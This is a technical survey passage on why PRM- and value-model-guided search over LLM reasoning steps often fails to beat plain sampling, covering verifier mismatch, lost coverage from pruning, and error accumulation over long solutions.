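Average step quality could decline without any solution getting worse. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) points out that easy problems tend to finish early, so the solutions that run longest belong to harder problems. Suppose half the problems are easy, with an average step quality of 0.9, and end after 10 steps, while the other half have a quality of 0.5 and run for 30. The average across the solutions still running is 0.7 up to step 10 and 0.5 afterwards, though quality is constant within every solution.

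This change in the mix of problems cannot explain why stopping early raises accuracy. The other two explanations can, but overshooting by the generator is the simpler one because it also happens in unguided reasoning. The success of the stopping rule is also somewhat at odds with a severe shift, because the rule relies on the PRM's rewards to find the peak. Retraining the PRM on long solutions would help decide between the two explanations. If its scores then stopped declining, shift would be the better one.

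Even a perfectly accurate value model would not be enough to decide when to stop. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* shows that stopping helps only if the current answer is more likely to be correct than the one the model would eventually give. If the value is 0.6, stopping is better when the current answer has an 80% chance of being right, and continuing is better when it has a 30% chance. The best signal also varies by subject. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* reports that on questions of fact, one model scored 52.4% when answering directly but only about 46% with two early-stopping methods.

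### Matching the verifier to the generator

Standard models can also be a poor match for a verifier. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, call a PRM *on-policy* if it was trained on solutions from the generator it will guide, and *offline* if it was trained on another model's solutions. They expect offline PRMs to score less accurately, but most searches use them because training a new PRM for every generator is expensive.

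Liu and colleagues guided Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with several offline PRMs. With PRMs from the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math series, search improved markedly as the budget grew. With Math-Shepherd and two RLHFlow PRMs, search stayed below majority voting. Best-of-N usually did better than search with these weaker PRMs, while search did better with the stronger ones. The researchers argue that selecting every step with a mismatched PRM confines the search to poor prefixes.

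Mismatch cannot fully explain the difference between PRMs. The Skywork and Qwen PRMs were not trained on Llama-3.1's solutions either, yet they guided it well. They are also better at detecting errors in general, and Liu and colleagues found that search accuracy rose with that ability. A good offline PRM may therefore guide search better than a poor on-policy one. Agrawal and colleagues' retrained PRM also improved search with a generator from another family. Generator size mattered too, since within the Qwen2.5 family search beat best-of-N for small generators but did worse than it for large ones.

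The clearest sign that training data affects a PRM's guidance is solution length. The two RLHFlow PRMs share a base model but were trained on solutions from different generators, averaging 237 and 333 tokens. With the same generator and budget, search used nearly twice as many tokens when guided by the PRM trained on longer solutions. In one example, the PRM trained on shorter solutions gave high scores to short solutions and led the search to a wrong answer.

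*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured this more directly. It paired each of two PRMs with each of two generators on 50 MATH questions and estimated each PRM's uncertainty by *Monte Carlo dropout*, which scores the same text repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. The scores varied significantly more on text from unfamiliar generators. In one search, the *Math-Shepherd* PRM gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct alternative. The standard deviation was 0.18 for the wrong step and 0.03 for the correct one, so the wrong step led by only half the standard deviation of its own score.

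Rollout labels can be wrong for a generator regardless of its style, because it may succeed from different prefixes than the model that wrote the rollouts. Yang and colleagues used rollouts from two models to label the same 1,000 solutions. The labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer. Even a verifier that learned one model's labels perfectly would be wrong about some prefixes for another generator.

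### From mathematics to code

Fadeeva and colleagues' losses on science and logic questions suggest that a mathematical PRM transfers badly to other subjects, and *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports limited generalisation even between sets of mathematics problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, found the opposite for programming. They trained one PRM on mathematical solutions and another on code, both starting from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and used each to select programs from three generators. These are averages over four programming benchmarks:

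| Generator | Unguided | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics PRM beat the majority vote in 11 of the 12 combinations of generator and benchmark, and on average it did slightly better than the PRM trained on code. A PRM can therefore remain useful when the subject changes. Its advantage over the vote was smallest with the reasoning model (1.1 points, compared with 4.7 and 2.4 for the other two generators), which fits the difficulty with reasoning text that Dontsov and colleagues describe.

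Chen and colleagues appear to have used best-of-N for this comparison, so it does not test whether a mathematics PRM can score unfinished programs. The result also may not extend to smaller verifiers. A 72-billion-parameter language model has learned a good deal about code before any PRM training, and training on mathematical data may mainly have taught it to express that knowledge as a score. The 7-billion-parameter PRM that failed on science and logic had less general knowledge.

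PRMs can also make opposite kinds of errors on unfamiliar problems. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) tests them on several patterns of reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was right about 90.8% of correct steps but only 42.9% of wrong ones. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM was right about 22.7% of correct steps and 93.0% of wrong ones, so no single correction to the scores would suit both models.

### Prefixes that only a search produces

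Even when a verifier was trained on the same generator and problems it is used with, it can end up scoring text unlike its training data, because search changes what the generator writes. Each selected step becomes part of the context for the next one, so the prefix increasingly reflects whatever the verifier tends to score highly.

Suppose one in five continuations only restates earlier work, independently at each step, and the verifier always ranks a restatement first. Plain sampling produces eight restatements in a row once in 390,625 solutions. A search that picks the best of five continuations has a 67% chance of finding a restatement at each step, so it produces eight in a row about 4% of the time. A training set of 75,000 ordinary solutions would probably contain no example of such a prefix, so the verifier would not have learned from training to give it a low score.

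The stalled searches that Snell et al. and Fadeeva et al. observed seem to fit this pattern. But search can also move the generator towards the verifier's training data. In Liu et al.'s comparison, it favoured solution lengths common in each PRM's training data, which could make the text more familiar to the verifier while making the answers worse.

In the theoretical model from Song and colleagues, an unfamiliar candidate appears with probability ε at each of *T* steps. When one does, the verifier picks a wrong prefix with probability at least ρ, and each wrong pick lowers the chance of success by at least Δ. Expected accuracy then falls by at least *T*ερΔ. With 10 steps, ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.3 and Δ = 0.1, the loss is at least 6 percentage points. The model holds ε constant, but if the search itself creates unfamiliar prefixes, ε rises as the solution grows, and later steps reduce accuracy more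 than earlier ones.

Two training methods partly counter this shift. Lightman and colleagues collected extra labels on wrong solutions that their current PRM had scored highly, the kind that selection tends to find. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* drew its training prefixes from four models and cut them at random points, which widens the range of the verifier's training text. Neither method trains on prefixes from the search itself.

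A direct test would compare a verifier's accuracy on prefixes from a search with its accuracy on prefixes from plain sampling, using the same generator, questions and prefix lengths. None of these experiments does this, and the failures could have other causes. Joo and Klabjan attribute them to noise, arguing that hopeless prefixes are more likely to receive a spuriously high score as reasoning gets deeper. Their improved selection rule beat the other methods they tested in 14 of 16 settings without any retraining, so at least part of the loss comes from how the search uses the scores. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case in which beam search discards the best path even though the value function is computed exactly, so a shift from training data cannot explain the failure. With 20 steps, the failure persists at every beam width up to 512.

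## Discarding correct paths and losing diversity

Guided search can do worse than plain sampling even when the verifier usually chooses well. At every selection, the search deletes some prefixes and continues others several times, so its finished solutions end up sharing their early steps. If a shared step is wrong, they all fail. This lowers coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct.

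### Why shared steps lower coverage

Suppose a generator solves a problem 10% of the time. The chance that 32 independent samples all fail is 0.9³², or about 3%, so coverage, the chance that at least one succeeds, is about 97%. Suppose also that 30% of first steps are wrong and that no solution recovers from a wrong first step. If all 32 solutions continue from the same first step, coverage cannot exceed 70%.

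The table covers the cases between these two. The generator draws the first steps independently and writes the same number of solutions from each. One in seven solutions with a correct first step succeeds, which keeps the overall success rate at 10%.

| Separate first steps | Solutions from each | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32 | 69.5% |
| 2 | 16 | 87.1% |
| 4 | 8 | 93.5% |
| 8 | 4 | 95.5% |
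| 32 | 1 | 96.6% |

In every row, an average of 3.2 of the 32 solutions are correct. Sharing first steps leaves that average unchanged but clusters the correct solutions, so some runs contain many and others contain none.

A verifier can improve the choice of first step and still lower coverage. Suppose it raises the chance of a correct first step from 70% to 90% and has no influence after that. A single solution then succeeds 12.9% of the time instead of 10%. But when 32 solutions all continue from that one first step, coverage is 89.4%, compared with 96.6% for plain sampling. Guidance gives higher coverage only up to 17 solutions.

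In 2024, Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* described this kind of collapse in real search trees. When one step received a high score, the tree shrank to the path containing that step. Beam search with a small Llama generator did better than best-of-N overall on MATH, but on easy problems with large budgets it did worse than even majority voting. The team then divided the budget among independent searches, which worked better than a single beam search at large budgets and worse at small ones.

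Keeping more prefixes protects a search only if the verifier's errors on them are largely independent. Joo and Klabjan prove a lower bound on the chance that a beam keeps no *viable* prefix, meaning one that can still lead to a correct answer. They fix a cutoff score. If every viable prefix scores below it and at least *b* nonviable ones score above it, a beam of *b* prefixes keeps no viable prefix.

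For example, suppose 8 of 64 candidates are viable and all score below the cutoff, while each of the other 56 has a 5% chance of scoring above it. If the verifier's errors are independent, at least one of the 56 exceeds the cutoff 94% of the time, but eight or more do so less than 1% of the time. A beam of eight is therefore much safer than a beam of one. But if the 56 share a misleading early step and the verifier overrates them all together, they all exceed the cutoff 5% of the time, and the wider beam gives no extra protection.

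Pruning can discard correct paths even without a learned verifier. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) constructs a case in which a search that ranks prefixes by their probability under the generator discards the best path with constant probability, however large the sampling budget.

### Coverage with 1 to 32 finished solutions

The main measurements of lost coverage come from Yu, Li and Wang, who fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators on the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. They trained each value model on solutions sampled from the generator it would later guide, with 50 solutions per GSM8K problem and 100 per MATH problem. They trained the PRMs on the public step labels from *Math-Shepherd*. They compared coverage at equal numbers of finished solutions and averaged the results over three runs.

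With one finished solution, guided search was well ahead of plain sampling. On GSM8K, search with the PRM led by more than 20 percentage points with either generator, but plain sampling was ahead at 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, plain sampling overtook search with the value model at only 4 solutions. At 32, it led search with the value model by about 20 points and search with the PRM by nearly 30.

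The next table shows guided search's lead over plain sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points, by MATH's difficulty labels. For each of the last two rows, the researchers left all problems of that row's difficulty level out of the training data for both the generator and the verifier.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 finished solution | Value model, 32 finished solutions | PRM, 1 finished solution | PRM, 32 finished solutions |
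| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, held out | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, held out | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

When levels are weighted by their number of problems, the PRM's loss at 32 solutions is about 36 points, so "nearly 30" seems too low for this generator.

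Yu, Li and Wang conclude that the losses grow with problem difficulty and are larger on held-out levels. The value model's results fit both claims, but the PRM's loss peaks at Level 4 and grows by only 1 to 2 points when a level is held out. Holding out a level also changes the generator, so the value model's additional losses of 6.5 and 8.9 points do not isolate the effect of unfamiliar problems on the verifier.

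The value model learned from this generator's own solutions, so an unfamiliar generator cannot explain its losses on the ordinary levels. The researchers also found noise and missing labels in the *Math-Shepherd* data, which they suspect contributed to the PRM's weaker results. They did not test larger verifiers or more training data.

With the number of finished solutions fixed at eight, generating more candidates per step left coverage about the same or lowered it, although a perfect selector would have benefited from the extra choice.

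### Where failed searches lost the correct path

A search can fail because the generator never wrote a viable prefix or because the verifier dropped every viable one. To distinguish these causes, Yu, Li and Wang examined searches in which the value model compared 64 candidate prefixes at each step and kept 8. They had the generator finish each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called it viable if any rollout reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to selection when a step had viable candidates but the search kept none.

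| Problems | Generator | Failures from generation | Failures from selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | DeepSeekMath | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| GSM8K | Mistral | 16.5% | 83.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeekMath | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| MATH | Mistral | 22.9% | 77.1% |
| Level 4, held out | DeepSeekMath | 15.7% | 84.3% |
| Level 5, held out | DeepSeekMath | 18.8% | 81.2% |

Between 77% and 89% of failed searches had at least one viable prefix but discarded all of them. This is the most direct evidence that pruning causes the loss of coverage, but the labels probably overstate how much the verifier contributed.

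On a very hard problem, every prefix might have the same 2% chance of success. With 16 rollouts for each of 64 candidates, some candidates will almost certainly be labeled viable by luck alone. Eight prefixes chosen at random would all lack the label about 7.5% of the time, and over ten steps this would happen at least once in about 54% of searches. The method would count these as selection failures, although no verifier could have chosen better.

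A separate test covered only the first selection, with up to 256 candidate first steps. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had a viable first step among them, but the verifiers' success at keeping one improved only slightly, levelled off or fell. Even when the search kept 16 candidates, the verifiers did much worse than perfect selection, which fits the earlier account of picking the highest of many uncertain scores.

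Yu, Li and Wang also found that failures were most common at steps where few candidate prefixes were viable. Any imperfect selector would show much of this pattern. Choosing 8 of 64 prefixes at random misses every viable one about 0.2% of the time if 32 are viable, but 58% of the time if only 4 are. The pattern still matters in practice because viable prefixes are scarce on hard problems, where search was supposed to be most useful.

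### Relying less on the scores

Yu, Li and Wang tested two ways to reduce the damage. The first selects prefixes at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. The probability of drawing a prefix with score *v* is proportional to exp(*v*/τ), where τ is a temperature. At τ = 0.1, a prefix scored 0.9 is about 55 times as likely to be drawn as one scored 0.5. At τ = 10, it is only 1.04 times as likely, so the choice is almost uniform.

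The second remedy finishes each prefix once and has the same verifier score the finished solution. If that score is *r*, the prefix's new score is

λ*r* + (1 − λ)*v*

At λ = 1, the search ignores the original score. The table shows the percentage-point increase from each remedy in the share of selections that kept at least one viable prefix, using DeepSeekMath and the value model.

| Remedy | Setting | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, held out | Level 5, held out |
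| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted random selection | τ = 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Weighted random selection | τ = 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Weighted random selection | τ = 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| One rollout | λ = 0.5 | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| One rollout | λ = 0.75 | +1.4 | −0.3 | +3.0 | +2.2 |
| One rollout | λ = 1 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

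Random selection at τ = 10 kept a viable prefix more often than choosing the highest scores did, even though this selection is almost uniform if the value model's scores lie mostly between 0 and 1, as its training labels do. One explanation is that random selection spreads the surviving prefixes over many lines of reasoning, while the top scores often belong to similar prefixes that fail together.

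This measure favours variety, since one viable prefix among eight counts as much as eight viable ones. It does not measure the average quality of the surviving prefixes, and a search that always chose uniformly would be little better than plain sampling for producing a single answer. The gains apply to individual selections, and the researchers did not report how much either remedy raised the coverage of a complete search.

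The rollout helped less, although the generator must write a full solution for every candidate. The verifier then judges that solution without access to the correct answer. Ignoring the original score worked best on all four problem sets, which suggests that this verifier judged finished solutions more reliably than prefixes.

Random selection does not guarantee variety if the scores are overconfident. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, studied searches that resample prefixes in proportion to weights derived from a PRM. They measured variety by the effective sample size, 1/Σ*w*², where the weights *w* sum to 1. Eight equal weights give an effective sample size of 8, but one weight of 0.65 and seven of 0.05 give 2.3, so the search is effectively following about two prefixes.

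The PRM often gave confident scores early, when the text contained little evidence about the outcome, and a few prefixes then took most of the weight. On AIME problems, runs with a larger effective sample size succeeded more often. Variety may not have caused the success, because easy problems could produce both even weights and correct answers. Later stochastic decoders address this concentration of weight more directly.

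### What lost coverage is worth

Guided search did worse than unguided sampling when both produced the same number of finished solutions, even though it generated about eight times as much text. Matching the amount of text instead would have widened the gap.

Using coverage as the measure favoured plain sampling, because much of the extra coverage is useless unless a proof checker or test suite can identify the correct solution. Yu, Li and Wang acknowledge this limit and describe coverage as an upper bound on the accuracy of a final choice.

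*Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports how large the unused part can be. The figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the verifier and a budget of 32 for every method except the single solution.

| Generator | One solution | Majority vote | Best-of-32 | Beam search | Coverage of 32 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.1% | 50.2% | 52.6% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
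| Phi-4-mini | 34.1% | 44.4% | 45.2% | 46.8% | 63.3% |

Plain sampling found a correct solution far more often than any method returned one as its final answer. Beam search beat majority voting with both generators and roughly tied with best-of-32, so someone who needs one answer might still choose it. The results don't include beam search's own coverage, so they neither confirm nor contradict the earlier losses. Splitting the search into independent parts, as Hugging Face had proposed, gave 51.4% and 46.6%, no better than a single search at this budget.

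*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* found the same kind of gap with fewer samples. At least one of eight samples was correct on 79.8% of problems, but best-of-N solved significantly fewer because the PRM failed to rank the correct solutions first.

### Later evidence

Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B are old models, and newer generators may start with less coverage. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that training a model for reasoning substantially reduces the variety of its solutions. Such models do well with one sample but gain less from repeated sampling, so the gap between plain sampling and guided search could be smaller for them. The study did not test guided search, so this is an inference.

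Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026) report the closest later replication in *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*. They used Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked text and fills in positions gradually, not necessarily from left to right. Their search generated eight half-finished solutions, kept the one the verifier scored highest, and completed it eight different ways. The verifier, which they call a PRM, was a value model. The table gives results on GSM8K at nearly equal compute.

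| Method | Coverage of 8 candidates | Different answers per problem | Accuracy when the value model picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 81.1% | 4.31 | 42.8% |
| Guided search, keeping one | 67.3% | 1.75 | 65.2% |
| Weighted random resampling | 77.9% | 3.95 | 65.5% |

A single selection halfway through reduced coverage by almost 14 points and eliminated more than half of the different answers. Guided search still beat a majority vote over eight plain samples, which scored 60.1%. A verifier trained only on finished solutions scored 75.1% by picking from the plain samples, 10 points higher than guided search.

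Weighted random resampling recovered most of the coverage but almost none of the accuracy, because the same value model still made the final choice. Preserving correct paths is therefore not enough if the final selection misses them. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the loss came from guidance rather than the final choice. Accuracy was 65.5% when the value model chose among finished programs and 50.9% when it guided the writing.

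Zhan and colleagues used stored runs to estimate when pruning does the most harm. Keeping only the top-scored candidate would have removed every candidate that led to a correct answer in 46% of cases at the earliest stored state, 37% in the middle and 20% at the end. Keeping four candidates would have reduced the last two figures to 10% and 6%. Early pruning was worse because the early scores were poor predictors of success. When the text was almost entirely masked, a state that would succeed outscored one that would fail only 54% of the time, compared with 77% when the text was nearly complete.

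The trend in these removal rates is more trustworthy than the individual figures. A 20% removal rate at the end is hard to reconcile with the value model's 42.8% accuracy on eight finished samples, which is no better than picking at random. Diffusion models also produce text in a different order from ordinary language models, so the rates may not apply to step-level beam search.

Searching for high scores can reduce variety in images too. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated images from many random starting points and kept those that a classifier scored highest for the requested class. Larger searches improved the Inception Score, which rises when a separate classifier recognises images more confidently, but they also made the images more alike. With enough compute, the output approached *mode collapse*,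 in which a model produces only a few kinds of image. The classifiers scored each image separately, so the scores did not favour variety. This search compared only finished images, so selection can reduce variety even without pruning partial ones.

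## Errors that build up over long solutions

Guided search selects at every step, so a longer solution gives the verifier more chances to make mistakes, but also more chances to help if it is good. Suppose a generator stays on a correct path with probability 0.95 at each step and cannot recover from a mistake. Over 20 steps it succeeds 36% of the time. A verifier that raises the per-step probability to 0.97 increases success to 54%, and one that lowers it to 0.93 reduces success to 23%. Length magnifies a verifier's effect, but it doesn't make a helpful verifier harmful unless something else changes along the way, such as the quality of the scores.

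### Tree search on 23 problem sets

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared several kinds of guided search with unguided sampling on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The table gives averages over all the sets, weighted equally.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) | Reached a final answer |
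| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote, 8 samples | 71.4% | 82 | 98.2% |
| Best-of-8, ranked by last step's score | 72.7% | 82 | 98.2% |
| Search keeping 1 prefix, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 | 97.9% |
| Search keeping 1 prefix, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 | 98.2% |
| Beam search keeping 4 prefixes | 71.9% | 210 | 96.5% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 | 97.8% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 | 52.7% |

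Beam search scored half a point above the majority vote and generated about two and a half times as many tokens. Its gap to best-of-8 was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), so beam search wasted compute but did not clearly lose accuracy. The average for Monte Carlo tree search is misleadingly low because it scored 31.7% on one set of science and engineering questions, where best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Over the other 22 sets, tree search averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%.

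Only best-first search did badly. The paper gives no single-sample accuracy, but another result allows a rough estimate. Best-of-8 scored 67.6% when it ranked solutions by the *sum* of their step scores. That sum had an average correlation with correctness below 0.1, so choosing by it is close to choosing at random, and a single sample would probably have scored about the same. Best-first search was therefore probably some 20 points worse than a single sample.

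*Greedy best-first search* always extends the highest-scoring unextended prefix, regardless of its length. Almost half of these searches never reached an answer, and their output averaged 5.3 steps, compared with 9.4 for beam search. About 87% of the searches that finished were correct, assuming that no unfinished search could be, although the finished searches probably had the easier problems.

A likely reason is that the search compares prefixes of different lengths. Suppose every first step scores 0.99 and every second step scores 0.97. The search generates eight first steps and extends one of them. The other seven first steps outscore all the second steps, so the search extends those seven before going any deeper, which leaves it with 64 second steps to extend. If scores keep falling with length, the number of prefixes to extend grows eightfold at each level, and the search runs out of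 budget long before the tenth step. Beam search only compares prefixes with the same number of steps, and each round adds one step to the prefixes it keeps.

Cinquin and colleagues also tried a variant meant to favour longer prefixes, which finished 57.1% of the time and scored 48.1%. However, the formula in the paper multiplies each score by the number of steps remaining before the length limit, which favours *shorter* prefixes. If the code used the same formula, the experiment did not test the intended remedy.

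### Weak scores for early steps

Cinquin and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit from tree search to the PRM's scores being less reliable early in a solution. They found that the correlation between a prefix's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for about 25% of the variation in outcomes near the end and 14% ten steps earlier. Early selections matter most because they restrict everything that follows, but they are based on the least reliable scores. Zhan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their diffusion model.

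Some decline would occur even with a perfect value model, because the early steps of a solution don't fully determine its outcome. Suppose half of all first steps lead to success 80% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. The exact success probabilities of these steps would correlate with the outcome at only 0.22, while exact scores for finished solutions would correlate at 1. The measured decline therefore doesn't show that the PRM judges early steps worse than it could.

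The correlation also pools many problems, so part of it may reflect how hard the problems are rather than the quality of individual steps. The mix of problems also changes with distance from the end. The average sampled solution had 9.7 steps, so the figure for ten steps before the end comes only from longer solutions.

More direct evidence is that accuracy did not improve when the search chose from 20 candidate steps instead of 6, as the table shows. Cinquin and colleagues also designed an algorithm that decides how many candidates to sample. It samples again only when the expected improvement, E[max(0, *f* − *m*)], exceeds a set threshold, where *m* is the best score so far and *f* is the new candidate's score. For example, if the best score is 0.90 and there is a 10% chance of finding a 0.98, the expected improvement is 0.008, and a threshold of 0.05 would end the sampling. The algorithm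 scored 70.5% with that threshold and 71.4% with one that rose during the search, no better than the majority vote. Eight plain samples had much higher coverage than that, so the problem was probably in the scores.

Scores were also less reliable outside the PRM's training sets. The correlation between the last step's score and correctness averaged 0.63 on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the training problems, and 0.47 on the other 21 sets, although six of those sets had a higher correlation than GSM8K. In solutions long enough to measure scores about 30 steps before the end, the correlations at that point were low for both groups, and GSM8K and MATH no longer had an advantage.

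### Combining many step scores

A long solution also has more scores to combine, and each one contributes some error. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, prove a lower bound on how fast this error grows when a PRM multiplies its step scores. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the errors of the individual steps add up. Let σ² be the smallest variance of the error in one step's log score, and let γ limit how far errors on different steps cancel. For a solution with *T* steps, the mean squared error of the total log score is at least

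(σ² − 2γ)*T*

If the errors are independent (γ = 0) and each score is typically off by 5%, the product is typically off by about 10% after 4 steps, 20% after 16 and 40% after 64. The average squared error grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the typical error grows with the square root of that number.

Errors in earlier scores affect a guided search only when it compares prefixes with different histories, as beam search must when it keeps several prefixes. Two continuations of the same prefix share all their earlier scores, so the errors in those scores cancel when the search compares them.

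Lee and colleagues contrast PRMs with *outcome verifiers*, which give one score to a whole solution and whose error has a fixed upper limit in their analysis. They derive that limit by assuming that the variance of the error does not depend on length. Outcome verifiers may also make larger errors on longer text, so the mathematics alone does not show that they are more accurate than PRMs on long solutions.

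They tested the idea with best-of-N on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects including law and health. They trained a PRM and an outcome verifier, each in a standard version that outputs scores and a generative version that writes out its checks first. On mathematics, the standard PRM beat the standard outcome verifier, as earlier work had found. Across the 14 subjects, the two standard verifiers performed about equally, and the generative outcome verifier did best overall.

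As solutions got longer, both PRMs became worse than the outcome verifiers at judging whether the final answer was right. The effect on selection is less clear. This table shows how each verifier's improvement over a majority vote correlated with the average length of solutions in a subject:

| Verifier | Correlation between length and improvement |
| --- | --- |
| Standard PRM | −0.06 |
| Generative PRM | −0.61 |
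| Standard outcome verifier | +0.32 |
| Generative outcome verifier | +0.40 |

With only 14 subjects, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.53 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only the generative PRM's correlation is that strong, and its problem with long solutions has another possible cause. To build its training data, the researchers kept a written check only if its verdicts agreed with the step labels. Checks of long solutions often failed this test, so the PRM trained mainly on short ones. The improvement from the standard PRM, the kind most guided searches use, had almost no relation to length.

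These tests also scored each solution by the standard PRM's lowest step score, while the proof assumes the product of the step scores. The lowest score tends to fall as solutions get longer. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently, it rejects 18% of correct ten-step solutions and 55% of correct 40-step solutions. Best-of-N would then favour short solutions. A beam search that compares prefixes of equal length would avoid much of that bias.

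Longer solutions also give a model more chances to make a mistake and later correct it. In 15.3% of the ProcessBench solutions that Lee and colleagues examined, at least one step was wrong but the final answer was right. PRMs judged the outcome of these solutions especially badly, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones. The training labels mark every step after an error as wrong, and a larger model may learn that rule more thoroughly.

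### How a small relative error grows

Errors can accumulate through the selections themselves, even if the search never combines scores from different steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, by Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, analyses this with a search that keeps one prefix and samples the next step. Each step's probability is proportional to the generator's probability for it, multiplied by the verifier's score for the resulting prefix. If the scores are the exact chances of success, this *step-wise sampling* matches the target distribution, which is the generator's distribution restricted to correct solutions.

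The paper's first example has a generator that writes *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at each of *H* steps. A solution is correct if it contains no *c*. With *k* steps left, a prefix without a *c* has a true value of (2/3)^*k*. In the target distribution, every sequence of *a*s and *b*s is equally likely.

Now suppose the verifier overrates any prefix ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε and is otherwise exact. Step-wise sampling never picks *c*, but it picks *a* with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε). For ε = 0.1, that is 52.4% instead of 50%.

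Over 100 steps, the average number of *a*s rises from 50 to 52.4. The number normally has a standard deviation of 5, so the shift is about half a standard deviation. In general, the shift is proportional to ε*H* and the standard deviation is proportional to √*H*, so their ratio is proportional to ε√*H*. The last column of the table gives the approximate *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

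| Steps | Average number of *a*s, target | Average number of *a*s, search | Distance from the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 9% |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 19% |
| 400 | 200 | 209.5 | 37% |
| 1,600 | 800 | 838.1 | 66% |

A 10% error in the scores thus distorts the output more as solutions get longer. Every solution the search produces is still correct, whereas the unguided generator avoids *c* over 25 steps only once in about 25,000 attempts. The example proves only that the search becomes a less accurate sampler of correct solutions, which matters if someone wants varied or representative output.

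The errors accumulate because the scores are inconsistent with one another. For example, a prefix ending in *b* with two steps left scores 0.444, but its three continuations score 0.733, 0.667 and 0, which average 0.467. With an exact value model, the two numbers would be equal, since the chance of success from a prefix is the average over its possible continuations. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if a verifier's scores always satisfy this condition, the distance from the target does not grow with length. With relative errors of up to 10%, the distance stays below about 0.44 for a solution of any length. Training a verifier separately on many prefixes does not ensure that its scores satisfy the condition.

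Their second example is a verifier whose scores arrive one step late. The generator writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. In the target distribution, 1s appear 73% of the time. The verifier gives each prefix the exact value it had before its latest step, so both candidates for the next step always get the same score. The search therefore writes 1 half the time, which is no better or worse than the unguided generator. This happens even though every score is within a factor of two of the true value.

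Late scores are plausible in practice. A verifier may not recognise a bad choice of method until the next line produces an impossible quantity.

### A beam search that fails with exact values

In the earlier example, beam search fails despite exact values because a prefix's average outcome is not always the right quantity to maximise. In Rohatgi and colleagues' version, the generator writes *H* random bits. If the first bit is 1, the reward is always 2^(1 − *H*/2). If the first bit is 0, the reward is 1 when every bit in the second half is 0, and otherwise there is no reward.

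For *H* = 20, starting with 1 guarantees a reward of 1/512. Starting with 0 gives a 1 in 1,024 chance of the full reward, so its average value is half as high. The next nine bits don't change these values. By the tenth bit there are 512 prefixes that start with 1, and each scores higher than any prefix that starts with 0. A beam of up to 512 prefixes therefore drops every path to the full reward and ends with 1/512.

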